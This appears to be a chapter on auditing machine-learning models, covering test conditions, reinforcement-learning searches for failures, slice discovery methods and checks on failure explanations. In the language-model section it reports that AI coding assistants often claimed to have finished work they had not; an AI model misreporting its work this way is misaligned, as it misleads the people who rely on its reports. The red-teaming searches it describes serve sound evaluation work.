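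Hawkins lists six conditions for the stop-sign model: rain, fog, glare, general light level, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Three or four levels of each give 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for images of every viable combination, but the original collection has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, an average of about 1,200 per type. A sign with that many images can't have one for every combination unless many combinations are impossible. The developers added synthetic images where they had too few of heavy rain, but these are only useful if they resemble real rain closely enough.

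Narrowing the operating domain can shorten the list. If software rejects every dark image and the car has a safe response when that happens, 1,152 combinations are left to test for the stop-sign model.

An auditor can also rank combinations by how likely they are in the place of use, and drop heavy snow for a camera in Singapore. Ranking by likelihood alone has the same fault as the average score, because a rare condition gets few tests however much harm it does. Ranking by severity alone can use up the budget on disasters that almost never happen. It is better to multiply likelihood by severity. Suppose night makes up 10% of photos and an error there costs 16 cents, while fog makes up 1% and an error costs 400 cents. If the classifier failed every time, errors at night would cost an average of 1.6 cents per photo taken and errors in fog 4 cents, so the auditor should test fog first. The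 likelihood of a combination is harder to estimate than that of a single condition, because conditions such as fog and poor light often occur together.

Pairwise testing doesn't require these estimates. It includes every pair of levels from different conditions, such as dim light with a steep camera angle, but not every larger combination. For six conditions at five levels each, 25 well-chosen cases are enough. But those cases contain only a fifth of the three-way combinations, so they could easily miss the experts' example of fog, low light and a hidden sign.

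Pairwise testing also works best for software that fails every time under the same conditions. If night is one of five light levels, five of the 25 cases are at night. With one photo per case, the classifier would get all five right about 8% of the time, and the test would miss its weakness at night. Each case therefore needs several photos, and the number depends on how precise the result must be. It is sensible to use pairs for breadth, add the severe combinations that experts name, and record the rest as untested.

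### Language models

For a language model, the kind of task and what the model has permission to do are more useful test conditions than physical ones such as light and weather, because users can type anything. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analysed 547 reported incidents with AI coding assistants. The incidents were concentrated in tasks where the assistant could change files or settings, especially fixing bugs and setting up software. Assistants often reported that they had finished work when they hadn't. These are counts of reports rather than failure rates, so bug fixing may account for many incidents simply because programmers ask for it more often.

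*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists 15 kinds of failure. Some arise in the model's reasoning, some in the input it receives, and others in the surrounding system, for example when the model calls a tool incorrectly. An auditor who tests only the model will miss many of the last group.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe tasks by the abilities they require. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. For example, a puzzle about where a person will look for a marble that someone else has secretly moved may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people.

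The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time on questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, and repeating the hardest ones 500 times would have lowered that average to below 40% without changing the 4.3. Unlike the average, the ability score doesn't depend on the mix of questions, but a 50% success rate is too low for most uses. An auditor who needs 95% has to find the lower level of demand at which the model reaches it.

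With 18 scales at six levels, there are about 100 trillion combinations, too many to test. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's ratings. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the program predicted a higher chance of success for the first 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for entirely new test collections.

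Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, named after the method, puts the accuracy of its predictions at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 paper, so always predicting success would have been right about 71% of the time. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a smaller set of test questions, which makes testing cheaper.

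The method has been tried only on text questions with answers that a computer can grade, and few of them were hard enough to challenge the best models. It also can't determine the right answer when experts disagree. A requirement can sometimes avoid the dispute by covering only the part of an answer on which they agree. For example, a health chatbot might be required to recommend emergency care in at least 99% of conversations about a listed set of emergencies, even when the user leaves out one of the main symptoms. Doctors would then only have to agree on which emergencies to list.

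## Searching for the conditions under which the model fails

The simplest way to work through a list of conditions is grid testing, in which the auditor tries every combination. It suits short lists. With two light levels and two distances, the photo classifier has only four combinations, so the auditor can take many photos of each. Longer lists soon have too many combinations to test, and the auditor spends as much effort on those the model handles easily as on those where it fails. A grid also leaves gaps between the tested values, so an auditor who tries camera angles of 0 and 30 degrees does not find out whether the model fails at 15 degrees.

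Random testing picks combinations of conditions at random, so an auditor can stop at any time and can test values between the levels of a grid. However, it is slow to find rare failures. If a fraction *q* of tests fail, an auditor needs 1/*q* tests on average to find the first failure. Suppose the classifier fails on backlit people in fog, and one photo in 1,000 shows such a scene. A random sample of 1,000 photos then has a 37% chance of including no such scene.

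Neither method learns from its own results. A directed search uses the outcome of earlier tests to choose the next one.

### Search by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, gets a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to choose the actions that earn more. Sagar and colleagues reward the agent for making another model fail. When they audit an image classifier, each round has five steps:

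1. A program draws a picture at random from a labelled collection.
2. The agent chooses how far to rotate the picture, how much to darken it and how much to change its colour saturation. With five levels of each, it has 125 combinations to choose from.
3. The audited model labels the altered picture.
4. The program compares this label with the correct one and works out the reward.
5. The agent revises its estimate of how much reward that alteration brings.

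If the label is right, the agent loses a point. If it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = K \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability the model assigned to its wrong label and *K* is a scaling constant. (The full formula has a small extra term that prevents division by zero.) A wrong label with *p* = 0.9 earns 2.2*K*, and one with *p* = 0.6 earns 0.4*K*. Below 0.5 the reward is negative, so the agent learns to avoid errors about which the model was hesitant. The search therefore favours confident mistakes. Those are the most likely to mislead a user, but an auditor who relies on this reward could overlook a region full of hesitant ones.

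The agent stores its estimates in a neural network known as a deep Q-network, or DQN. For a picture *s* and an alteration *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from that choice. In the standard form of the method, each result *r* corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *s*′ is the altered picture, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. When an alteration earns more than expected, its estimated value rises and the agent chooses it more often. To stop the agent from settling on certain alterations too early, the researchers made all its choices random at first and reduced the random share to 60% by the end.

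The search can be wide or local. In the wide search, the agent can jump to any combination of conditions, so it can find failures in areas that are far apart. Once an auditor has picked an area to inspect, the local search starts from a known combination and changes the conditions in small, fixed steps. The agent loses 5 points for each step, which encourages it to find the shortest route to a failure. With the classifier ResNet50, the agent chose strong darkening but little rotation or change of saturation, which suggests that darkness contributed most to the errors. If the local search starts from an unaltered picture, it measures how much change the model can withstand.

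The same scheme works for other kinds of model. With programs that summarise text, the agent chose among 16 edits, such as adding misspellings or changing verb tenses, and received a higher reward when the summary had less in common with one written by a person. With the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, the agent filled the blanks in 21 prompts with an attribute, a profession and a place, for example "unique", "scientist" and "corporate office". People rated the images for bias and quality. The agent made similar choices when it was guided by an automatic measure of the mismatch between prompt and image, so an auditor may be able to save most of the human effort.

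Sagar and colleagues present the results as a three-dimensional map, with one axis for each condition. The colour of a point shows how strongly the agent favours that combination, and its size shows how consistent the preference is. An auditor can select a point to see examples of failures there. Combinations that the agent never visited remain untested, even if they are close to ones that worked.

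The colours rank the combinations but don't show failure rates, because they come from a formula that turns the *Q* estimates into probabilities adding up to 1. If the model failed equally often under all 125 combinations, each would get 0.8%, whether it failed every time or never.

The search adds little computing time when the audited model is slow. A thousand steps with the image generator took 1,495 seconds, compared with 1,470 for random search. The researchers also ran the method on a space of 15,625 combinations, the number produced by six conditions with five levels each, and computing time did not grow exponentially. But 1,000 steps could test at most about 6% of those combinations, so a quick search can leave most of them untested.

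### What a count of failures means

Sagar and colleagues compared the agent with random search and with four simple rules, such as testing one kind of picture until the model classified it correctly five times in a row. The classifiers are old, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Failures, random search | Failures, best simple rule | Failures, agent |
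|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 33 | 44 | 499 |
| ResNet50 | 80.9% | 22 | 22 | 153 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 85.8% | 13 | 22 | 109 |

These counts are probably not totals. AlexNet mislabels more than 43% of unaltered pictures, so a random search of 1,000 steps should find over 400 failures, not 33. A follow-up paper, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), reports what looks like the same measure under the name "Max Count". The 499 may therefore be the number of failures at the one combination where the agent found the most. If so, the agent was very good at returning to a weak spot, but it didn't necessarily find fifteen times as many ways for AlexNet to fail as the random search did.

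The follow-up compared three learning algorithms on the image generator. The DQN had a maximum count of 812, compared with 26 for PPO and 47 for A2C, which both draw their actions from a probability distribution. Yet the DQN collected the least total reward, because it kept choosing a few combinations while the other two spread their choices widely. The team recommends a DQN for locating one failure quickly, and PPO or A2C for finding many different ones.

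Before the search, the follow-up also shortens the list of conditions by dropping any word whose contribution to the reward is below average. This saves time, but it can remove a word that causes failures only when combined with particular other words.

A search can find more failures by asking similar questions repeatedly. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to ask a second model questions about photos and draw out wrong answers. When they rewarded only valid questions that were answered wrongly, the second model failed on 66.7% of valid questions, but the questioner kept using a few templates such as "How many...". The researchers then reduced the reward for questions that resembled earlier ones in wording or meaning. The failure rate fell to 47.6%, while the number of skills tested rose from 108 to 126. An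 auditor would learn more from the second search, despite its lower failure rate. However, six skills, including detecting clouds, came up only in simpler searches.

None of these figures measures how common failures are in use, because the search chooses tests in order to find failures. Suppose an agent auditing the photo classifier learns to prefer night photos and spends 900 of its 1,000 tries on them. At the error rates in the original test, it would find about 361 failures, compared with 50 in the designer's test set, even though the classifier is the same. An auditor needs a separate sample to estimate the failure rate in use.

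How many failures a search finds also depends on the strength of the searcher. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, the same model failed on 29% of the questions from a small questioner and 39% of those from a larger one. If a search finds no failures, the model may be sound or the search may have been weak.

### Clustered and scattered failures

The best search strategy depends on where the failures lie. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested four programs that control simulated machines. One balances a pole on a cart, one lands a spacecraft, one drives a car out of a valley, and one makes a humanoid robot walk. The programs failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests.

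The researchers mapped the failures in the first three tasks and found two patterns. Some failures formed blocks of neighbouring starting conditions, while others were single points surrounded by successes. Programs trained with different algorithms had blocks in similar places, mostly where the task was hardest.

The method begins where people expect the task to be hardest, then places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If an auditor has tried brightness levels of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test, and the one after that is at 0.5. The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure. The last column covers three rival methods that look for failures where the program under test earns low reward.

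| Task | Random | Hardest first, then spread out | Reward-guided methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 492 | 63 | 1,617–2,341 |
| Spacecraft | 533 | 70 | 567–616 |
| Car in valley | 2,177 | 444 | 96–1,502 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117–1,789 |

On the cart and spacecraft tasks, all three reward-guided methods did worse than random testing. Every successful cart run earned the same reward, so the rewards could not guide the search toward failures. On the spacecraft task, some safe landings earned low rewards and drew the search to the wrong area. On the valley task, low rewards surrounded the failures, and one method needed only 96 tests. On the humanoid task, the advantage that spreading out the tests had over two of the three rival methods could be due to chance.

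These results are compatible with the success of reinforcement learning on image classifiers, which failed often and gave a reward that varied with their confidence, so the agent had useful feedback from the start. A model that almost never fails gives little feedback, so an auditor should begin by spreading tests out. Lin and colleagues also note that searches which concentrate on known failures can miss others. One such search found many failures with the cart but none in another area where the program also failed, and more tests would have been unlikely to find any there.

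Searching the hardest cases first worked here because the physics of each task makes some starting points harder than others. Even so, the failures in the valley lay slightly to one side of where they were expected. People are worse at judging what is hard for image and language models, so an auditor should rely less on such expectations there.

The photo classifier's failures at night are clustered, so a few well-spaced tests would probably reveal the weakness. Its ten daytime errors may be scattered. If so, the auditor can infer little about similar photos from a failure on one, and no directed search will do much better than chance. The auditor also cannot describe scattered failures as a condition for users to avoid.

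Bayesian optimisation also depends on neighbouring conditions giving similar results. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts a failure score for every untried combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a combination where failure looks likely or the prediction is very uncertain. In the comparison by Sagar and colleagues, this method got stuck in one area when there were many combinations. But they used a basic version, and modified ones may work better, particularly with separate choices such as words.

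Searches for small adversarial changes stay much closer to the starting input. The fast gradient sign method calculates how each pixel should change to increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The result matters if someone might attack the model, but it doesn't help users avoid failures, because they can't see the noise. AlexNet remained vulnerable to large combined changes in rotation, darkness and saturation even after training on such examples.

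### Searching without running every test

A classifier can label thousands of altered pictures in minutes, but a robot arm has to carry out each test physically, which is slow and may cause damage. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that runs on a learned map instead of the robot.

The researchers first run the robot under different conditions, such as new table colours, objects and lighting, and label each trial as a success or a failure. A neural network then converts a picture of the scene and a short text description into 512 numbers, which serve as coordinates. Part of its training minimises the following quantity for pairs of trials at distance *d*:

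$$\ell = \begin{cases} d & \text{if the outcomes match}\\ \max(0,\ m-d) & \text{if they differ}\end{cases}$$

This pulls trials with the same outcome together and pushes trials with different outcomes at least a distance *m* apart, so failures and successes end up in separate areas of the map.

An agent then moves around the map. For each point it proposes, the program uses the outcome of the nearest real trial, so the robot doesn't move during this stage. The agent earns a reward for finding a failure, but the reward is smaller if the point is far from any real trial, and the agent loses points for repeating a choice. Afterwards, it can rank conditions by how likely they are to make the robot fail, including conditions nobody has tried.

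To test the rankings, the researchers showed the agent 500 pairs of trials, one successful and one failed. It rated the failed trial as riskier in about 81% of pairs, averaged over three simulated tasks. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that has since been superseded, scored 54% after seeing five examples, compared with 50% for guessing. On 21 variations missing from the training data, RoboMD's accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% across four simulated tasks. It also correctly ranked four objects by difficulty for a real robot arm, including a piece of bread that was new to it.

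RoboMD reduces the number of real trials needed but still requires some. People choose the first conditions from experience and assumptions, and predictions for all other conditions are based on how closely they resemble those on the map. If the robot fails with a red table in the trials, it may be reasonable to predict failure with a black one. But there is no sound basis for predicting the effect of a hazard unlike anything in the trials, as reflective strips would have been for a braking system tested only with ordinary clothes. A predicted failure is a good reason to run a real test, but a condition remains untested even when RoboMD predicts success.

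### Searching for what language models get wrong

A search for capability failures looks for ordinary questions that a model gets wrong, whereas much automated testing of language models tries to make them produce forbidden content. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions from existing tests and has a second language model, usually GPT-5.2, write new ones. This second model can search the web and run code to establish the correct answers, and the method accepts only questions whose answers it can check.

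The search alternates between new topics and small variations on questions already tried, much like the wide and local searches for image classifiers. Each question becomes a node in a tree, and the questions derived from it become its branches. To decide which node *v* to extend next, the program calculates

$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where *p̂*(*v*) is the share of questions derived from *v* that the model got wrong, *N*(*v*) is the number of those questions, and *N*(*u*) is the same number for the node above. The second term favours nodes that the search has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5 and *N*(*u*) is 12. A node with 6 failures in 10 tries scores 0.85, and one with 1 failure in 2 scores 1.06. The program extends the second one next, because two tries are too few to judge it.

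The researchers tested 12 models, all weaker than today's best. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 36% to 46% of the generated questions wrong and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% wrong, depending on the source of the starting questions. An earlier automated method had produced error rates of 38% to 67% with Llama. Each test case cost less than $0.10. As with the image classifiers, these rates are for questions that the search selected for difficulty.

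The search also found a wider variety of failures than existing tests did. When the researchers grouped DeepSeek-V3.2's failures by kind of error, about 110 from the search fell into 10 groups, while about 120 from existing tests fell into 4. Many failures fitted no group. The reported "noise rate", which seems to be the share of such failures, was between 32% and 51% for the five models listed, so language models may have scattered failures as well as clustered ones.

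This kind of search requires a reliable judge. If GPT-5.2 writes a question and supplies the wrong answer, a correct response counts as a failure. Code can check a calculation but not whether advice was sensible, and a judge may struggle to assess answers from a more capable model. Even with photos, when Jain and colleagues asked people to check 1,200 answers, those people agreed with the automatic judge only 75% of the time.

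Automated search can still help with the hazards nobody has listed. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a search on a small model that answers questions about images. The developers supplied a list of suspected weaknesses, and the search drew images from each source *s* with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat r_s$$

where |*S*| is the number of sources, *r̂* is the failure rate so far, and ε is 0.35. The first term keeps every source in play, even one with no failures yet. Over several rounds, the search revised all the suspected weaknesses and found kinds of failure missing from the developers' list, including nonsensical arithmetic and refusals to answer.

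### Repair and the next search

After a search finds failures, people still have to decide which ones matter where the model will be used. In Sagar and colleagues' experiments, people made between one and four such choices.

The researchers repair the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. Stable Diffusion produced too many images of men for certain prompts, so they used another image generator to make equal numbers of male and female images for the worst combination, then trained Stable Diffusion on them. The ratio of men to women in its images fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from about 62% men to 54%. Images in which people couldn't tell the person's gender became 43% less common.

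The leading failure then moved from a "distinct artist" in a research centre to a "distinct scientist" in a corporate office. Similarly, deleting a random word caused the most trouble for a summarising program before its repair, and repeating one did afterwards. The researchers count a repair as successful if the average gap shrinks under the conditions they chose, so a repair can count as successful even if the model gets worse under other conditions. They therefore recommend repeating the search after each repair, and an auditor can't rely on earlier results for the repaired model.

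RoboMD's findings also helped repair the model. Fine-tuning on the failures it ranked highest raised one robot's success rate from 67.9% to 92.8%. Fine-tuning on all known failures used about seven times as much data but raised the rate to only 85.5%.

*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) also records the stage at which a task goes wrong. The robot practises in 128 parallel simulations. If it grasps a block but drops it on the way, the training signal gives credit for the grasp and none for the stage that failed. In trials with a real robot arm, this method succeeded 76 times out of 90 in familiar conditions, compared with 73 for a standard reinforcement learning method. With a new tablecloth, background and lighting, and with objects in random positions, it succeeded 65 times, compared with 61 for the standard method. These differences are small enough to be chance, and even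 the better method failed in more than a quarter of the trials under the new conditions.

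## Describing failures in words and checking the descriptions

After a search, an auditor has a list of errors, such as 50 photos that the photo classifier labeled wrong. A user can't do much with this list. A description like "often wrong at night" is more useful, because the user can apply it to photos the auditor never saw. A short description of a group of inputs on which the model often errs is called a failure pattern. *What could go wrong?* (2024) treats finding such descriptions as a research task in its own right.

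Photos rarely come with notes on everything that might matter, such as lighting, so the designer usually can't just count the errors for each feature. Researchers have developed slice discovery methods to find slices, or groups of inputs that share a feature, with many errors. Some methods group similar inputs and then describe each group. Others label every input with its attributes and then look for combinations of attributes with many errors.

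### Grouping similar inputs

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a network trained on captioned pictures. The network turns each picture or phrase into a list of numbers, all of the same length, so that a picture and a phrase that fits it get similar numbers. A statistical model then sorts the pictures into groups with similar numbers, similar correct labels and similar predicted labels. The auditor chooses how much weight to give the labels. With no weight on them, the pictures in a group look alike but may include no more errors than usual, while with almost all the weight on them, the pictures share an error but may have nothing else in common that a person could name.

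To describe a group, Domino averages the numbers of its pictures, subtracts the average for the whole class, and picks the phrase *t* whose numbers $z_t$ best match the remainder:

$$\arg\max_t\; z_t \cdot (\bar z_{\text{group}} - \bar z_{\text{class}})$$

Suppose each photo in the classifier's test had only two numbers, one for darkness and one for the presence of a person. (Real lists have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings.) The photos of people whom the classifier missed at night average (0.8, 0.9), and all photos of people average (0.1, 0.9). Subtracting the second average from the first leaves (0.7, 0).

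| Phrase | Its numbers | Match with the group average | Match with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| "at night" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Without the subtraction, Domino would describe the group as "a person", which is true of the whole class and useless as a warning.

The last layer of the audited model also turns each input into numbers, and d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search those numbers for a compact region with large errors. Each input *i* gets a weight

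$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is its list of numbers, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and a larger τ makes the spotlight narrower. The method moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average error as large as possible. A person then looks at the inputs inside it and describes what they have in common.

The total weight has to stay above a minimum, or the spotlight would shrink to the single worst photo. Spotlights on 0.1% of the data were too small to show a common trait, and those on 10% included too many inputs with small errors. The researchers chose 2% for images, which would be 20 of the classifier's 1,000 photos.

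The researchers tried the method on a model that predicts gender from faces. The spotlights highlighted side views, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. In a test of language models on mostly English text, one spotlight highlighted Spanish passages, which the researchers had not expected.

### Labelling every input first

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The GPT model then tags every image for each attribute, such as "night" for lighting. A search program checks groups of images that share one tag, then two, then three. It reports a group if the audited model's accuracy on those images is more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy.

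For the photo classifier, that means below 75%. Suppose the tags include lighting, rain and whether a street lamp is in view:

| Group | Photos | Errors | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 40 | 60% | Reported |
| Night, lamp in view | 30 | 21 | 30% | Reported |
| Night, no lamp in view | 70 | 19 | 73% | Dropped, because accuracy is higher than for night as a whole |
| Night, lamp in view, rain | 6 | 6 | 0% | Dropped, because it has fewer than 10 photos |

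The minimum of 10 photos also saves time. Adding a tag can only shrink a group, so once a group is below the minimum, the program can skip every longer combination that contains its tags. With four attributes, this and other shortcuts made the search about 510 times faster than trying every combination. But the dropped groups are untested. For example, the classifier got all six rainy photos wrong, but rain would not appear in the report because six is below the minimum.

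With three attributes, HiBug2 produced 1,086 groups for a classifier of five kinds of bear and 11,357 for a small model that locates people's joints. Somebody would still have to choose which few to teach to users.

Some of these groups are probably accidents. The bear classifier was right about 78% of the time, so a group of ten pictures qualifies if five or more are wrong. Ten pictures drawn at random would qualify about 5% of the time, so in a search through 10,000 such groups, about 500 would qualify by chance. Larger groups are less likely to do so. On the whole, the reported groups do contain real information, since adding 500 training pictures chosen from the worst groups raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for 500 random pictures.

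Tags also can't express how objects in an image relate. "Bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't record which one is hiding the other. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with whole sentences, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some sentences from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images. A second model scores how well each object in the images fits each sentence, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a sentence if the audited model's errors become more common as the score rises.

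The test kept the description "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars", which sounds just as plausible, because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars hidden behind trees to decide on that description. The standard version of the test is rather lenient because it looks for the steepest rise in any stretch of scores, not a steady rise throughout. A stricter version based on rank correlation chose descriptions about equally well.

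### Testing the methods on known failures

An auditor can't tell how many real failures a method has missed, so researchers test methods on models whose failures they already know. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such cases from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some, they made one kind of picture rare in the training data. In others, they gave one kind many wrong labels, or made an irrelevant feature a good predictor of the answer. Their method, Domino, found the planted group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most about 24%. For photos, the phrase Domino ranked first to describe the group was correct in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. The researchers warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. Domino missed almost two-thirds of the planted failures, so it can't show that a model has none.

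Many of these tests use a score called Precision@10. The tester takes the ten most typical members of the group that the method found and counts how many belong to the known failure. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, report these averages for one type of model:

| Known failures | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0% | 25% | 62% | 83% |
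| Blond men, women in heavy make-up | 10% | 40% | 64% | 84% |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 13% | 50% | 86% | 91% |
| Two rare kinds of digit pair | 5% | 50% | 41% | 100% |

CB-SLICE works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and then derive the answer from them. It groups errors by the concepts behind them, so its descriptions refer to concepts the model used. Domino's phrases come from a separate network and can be badly wrong, as when it returned the word "man" for a group of misclassified women.

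In the bird pictures, the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds photographed over water, so saying that it fails on those birds is too broad. CB-SLICE traced one group of errors to land birds that the model took for medium-sized. Every medium-sized bird by a lake in the data was a water bird, so the model had learned to associate that combination with water birds. Somebody has to supply the concept labels for CB-SLICE, and it can't find failures that those labels don't cover.

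Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure whether a group hangs together without any such labels. They link each input to its nearest neighbours and calculate

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

where $q_{ij}$ is 1 if *j* is one of the nearest neighbours of *i*, and 0 otherwise. If every photo has ten links, a group whose links all stay inside it scores 10. The classifier's ten daytime errors, if scattered among 900 photos, would score close to 0. The method looks for a group that has both large errors and many internal links. On cases like Domino's, it had a Precision@10 of 61% for rare kinds of picture, compared with 53% for Domino, and 47% against 36% for misleading features.

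GH-ESD's test uses failures that occurred naturally in four object detection programs. Three researchers defined 21 patterns, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to patterns for this test and a similar one for outlining objects. GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 73%, compared with 63% for HiBug2. A language model judged 74% of GH-ESD's 102 descriptions relevant to the known patterns, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. But the researchers replaced every error outside the 21 patterns with the correct answer, which makes the test easier than a real audit, where scattered errors are mixed in with the patterns.

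Scores from different papers are not comparable. On the bird pictures, Domino scores 100% in the GH-ESD paper and between 53% and 72% in the CB-SLICE paper, where the researchers trained different models and took extra care to keep information about the known failures out of the process.

### Help from annotators and users

Finding a language model's failure patterns with no human input is hard, so Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, use a program that selects examples for a person to label. It starts with a few online comments that someone has already assigned to a group. It then picks the comment it is least certain about, a person labels whether that comment belongs to the group, and the program updates its predictions using the answer. The experiments used existing labels instead of a person's answers.

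For comments tagged "disagree", 250 answers out of a possible 12,504 were enough to sort new comments with 85.8% accuracy. That figure is less impressive if the group is small, since always answering "no" would be 80% accurate if a fifth of comments belonged. Groups such as comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred answers even with a simple classifier, probably because they share obvious words. The same classifier barely improved on "disagree" and "sad" before 1,000 answers. The method extends a group that somebody has already noticed, so it would not have found the Spanish passages by itself.

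Users can notice failures that developers never thought of. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) collected 163 short reports about a program that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether people are wearing glasses. Paid workers looked at photos the program had got wrong and wrote why they thought it had failed, for example because the frames were thin or transparent. The researchers also collected 55 reports about a program that writes captions, and asked how the caption was wrong, which is less obvious than with a yes-or-no answer. A visual tool then placed reports with similar words close together so that developers could spot patterns.

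Even many reports don't prove a pattern, because people report only errors. The program may do just as well on most people with transparent frames. The stated reason may also be wrong, for instance if everyone in those photos wore their glasses low on the nose. The approach works only where users can understand the input and see the output, so it would suit the photo classifier but not a model that takes brain recordings as input.

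Logs from robots and cars can provide similar material without anyone writing a report. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used one AI model to explain each recorded failure and another to sort the explanations into types. For robots doing kitchen tasks, a language model judged that the explanations matched those of experts in 76% of simulated failures and 57% of real ones. These logs also contain only failures, and if the first model explains a failure wrongly, the second puts it under the wrong type.

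### Convincing descriptions that are wrong

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slice discovery. They trained a model to recognise everyday objects and recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 pictures and described in words where the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others were random selections of errors.

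The researchers then looked for new pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough pictures to judge 136 of the 180 descriptions. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was clearly larger than chance would explain.

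Descriptions that fitted most of the pictures in a group were about as likely to be correct as descriptions overall. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups that the two methods produced.

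The likely reason is that these methods deliberately collect errors. Suppose 600 of the 900 daytime photos show a bicycle, and the photo classifier gets 592 of those right, or 98.7%. If it makes ten daytime errors in total, eight of them show a bicycle, so a designer who looks only at the errors could conclude that the classifier "fails on bicycles". Before judging the groups, the students had seen the model's accuracy for each type of object and 40 random pictures of it with the errors marked. That is a small sample for checking a particular description, and several students asked to see more examples. People without technical training would probably do no better.

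### Causes that did not survive testing

Explaining why a model fails is harder to get right than describing when it fails. In *Plausible Is Not Proven* (November 2026), Ali, Rayyan and colleagues tested several explanations for errors in depth estimation, where a model estimates how far away everything in a single photo is. Their main model was off by more than a factor of 1.25 on 2.7% of the pixels in an average indoor photo. These pixels formed 6,325 patches across 654 photos. A simple program assigned each patch a suspected cause, such as the edge of an object, a thin object, a blank surface, a reflection or poor light, or left it undecided.

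The researchers first compared the causes with existing notes on what the photos showed. They measured how often the program gave a higher score to a patch that had the feature than to one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. For edges, it did so 85% of the time on the original photos, 81% on computer-generated images and 69% on a third set with edges marked by hand. A single measurement of sudden changes in depth did equally well on the original photos. Most of these failures disappeared if the model was allowed to misplace an edge by two pixels, so many were tiny misalignments, possibly in the reference data.

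For reflections, the figure was 83% on the original photos but 39% on the generated images. The program had mostly learned to detect gaps in the depth sensor's readings, which often occur near mirrors and windows but are absent from generated images. For blank surfaces, the figures were 58% and 50%. Yet patches labeled as blank surfaces contained 65% of the failing area, so a summary of the model's failures would have given most weight to the cause with the least support.

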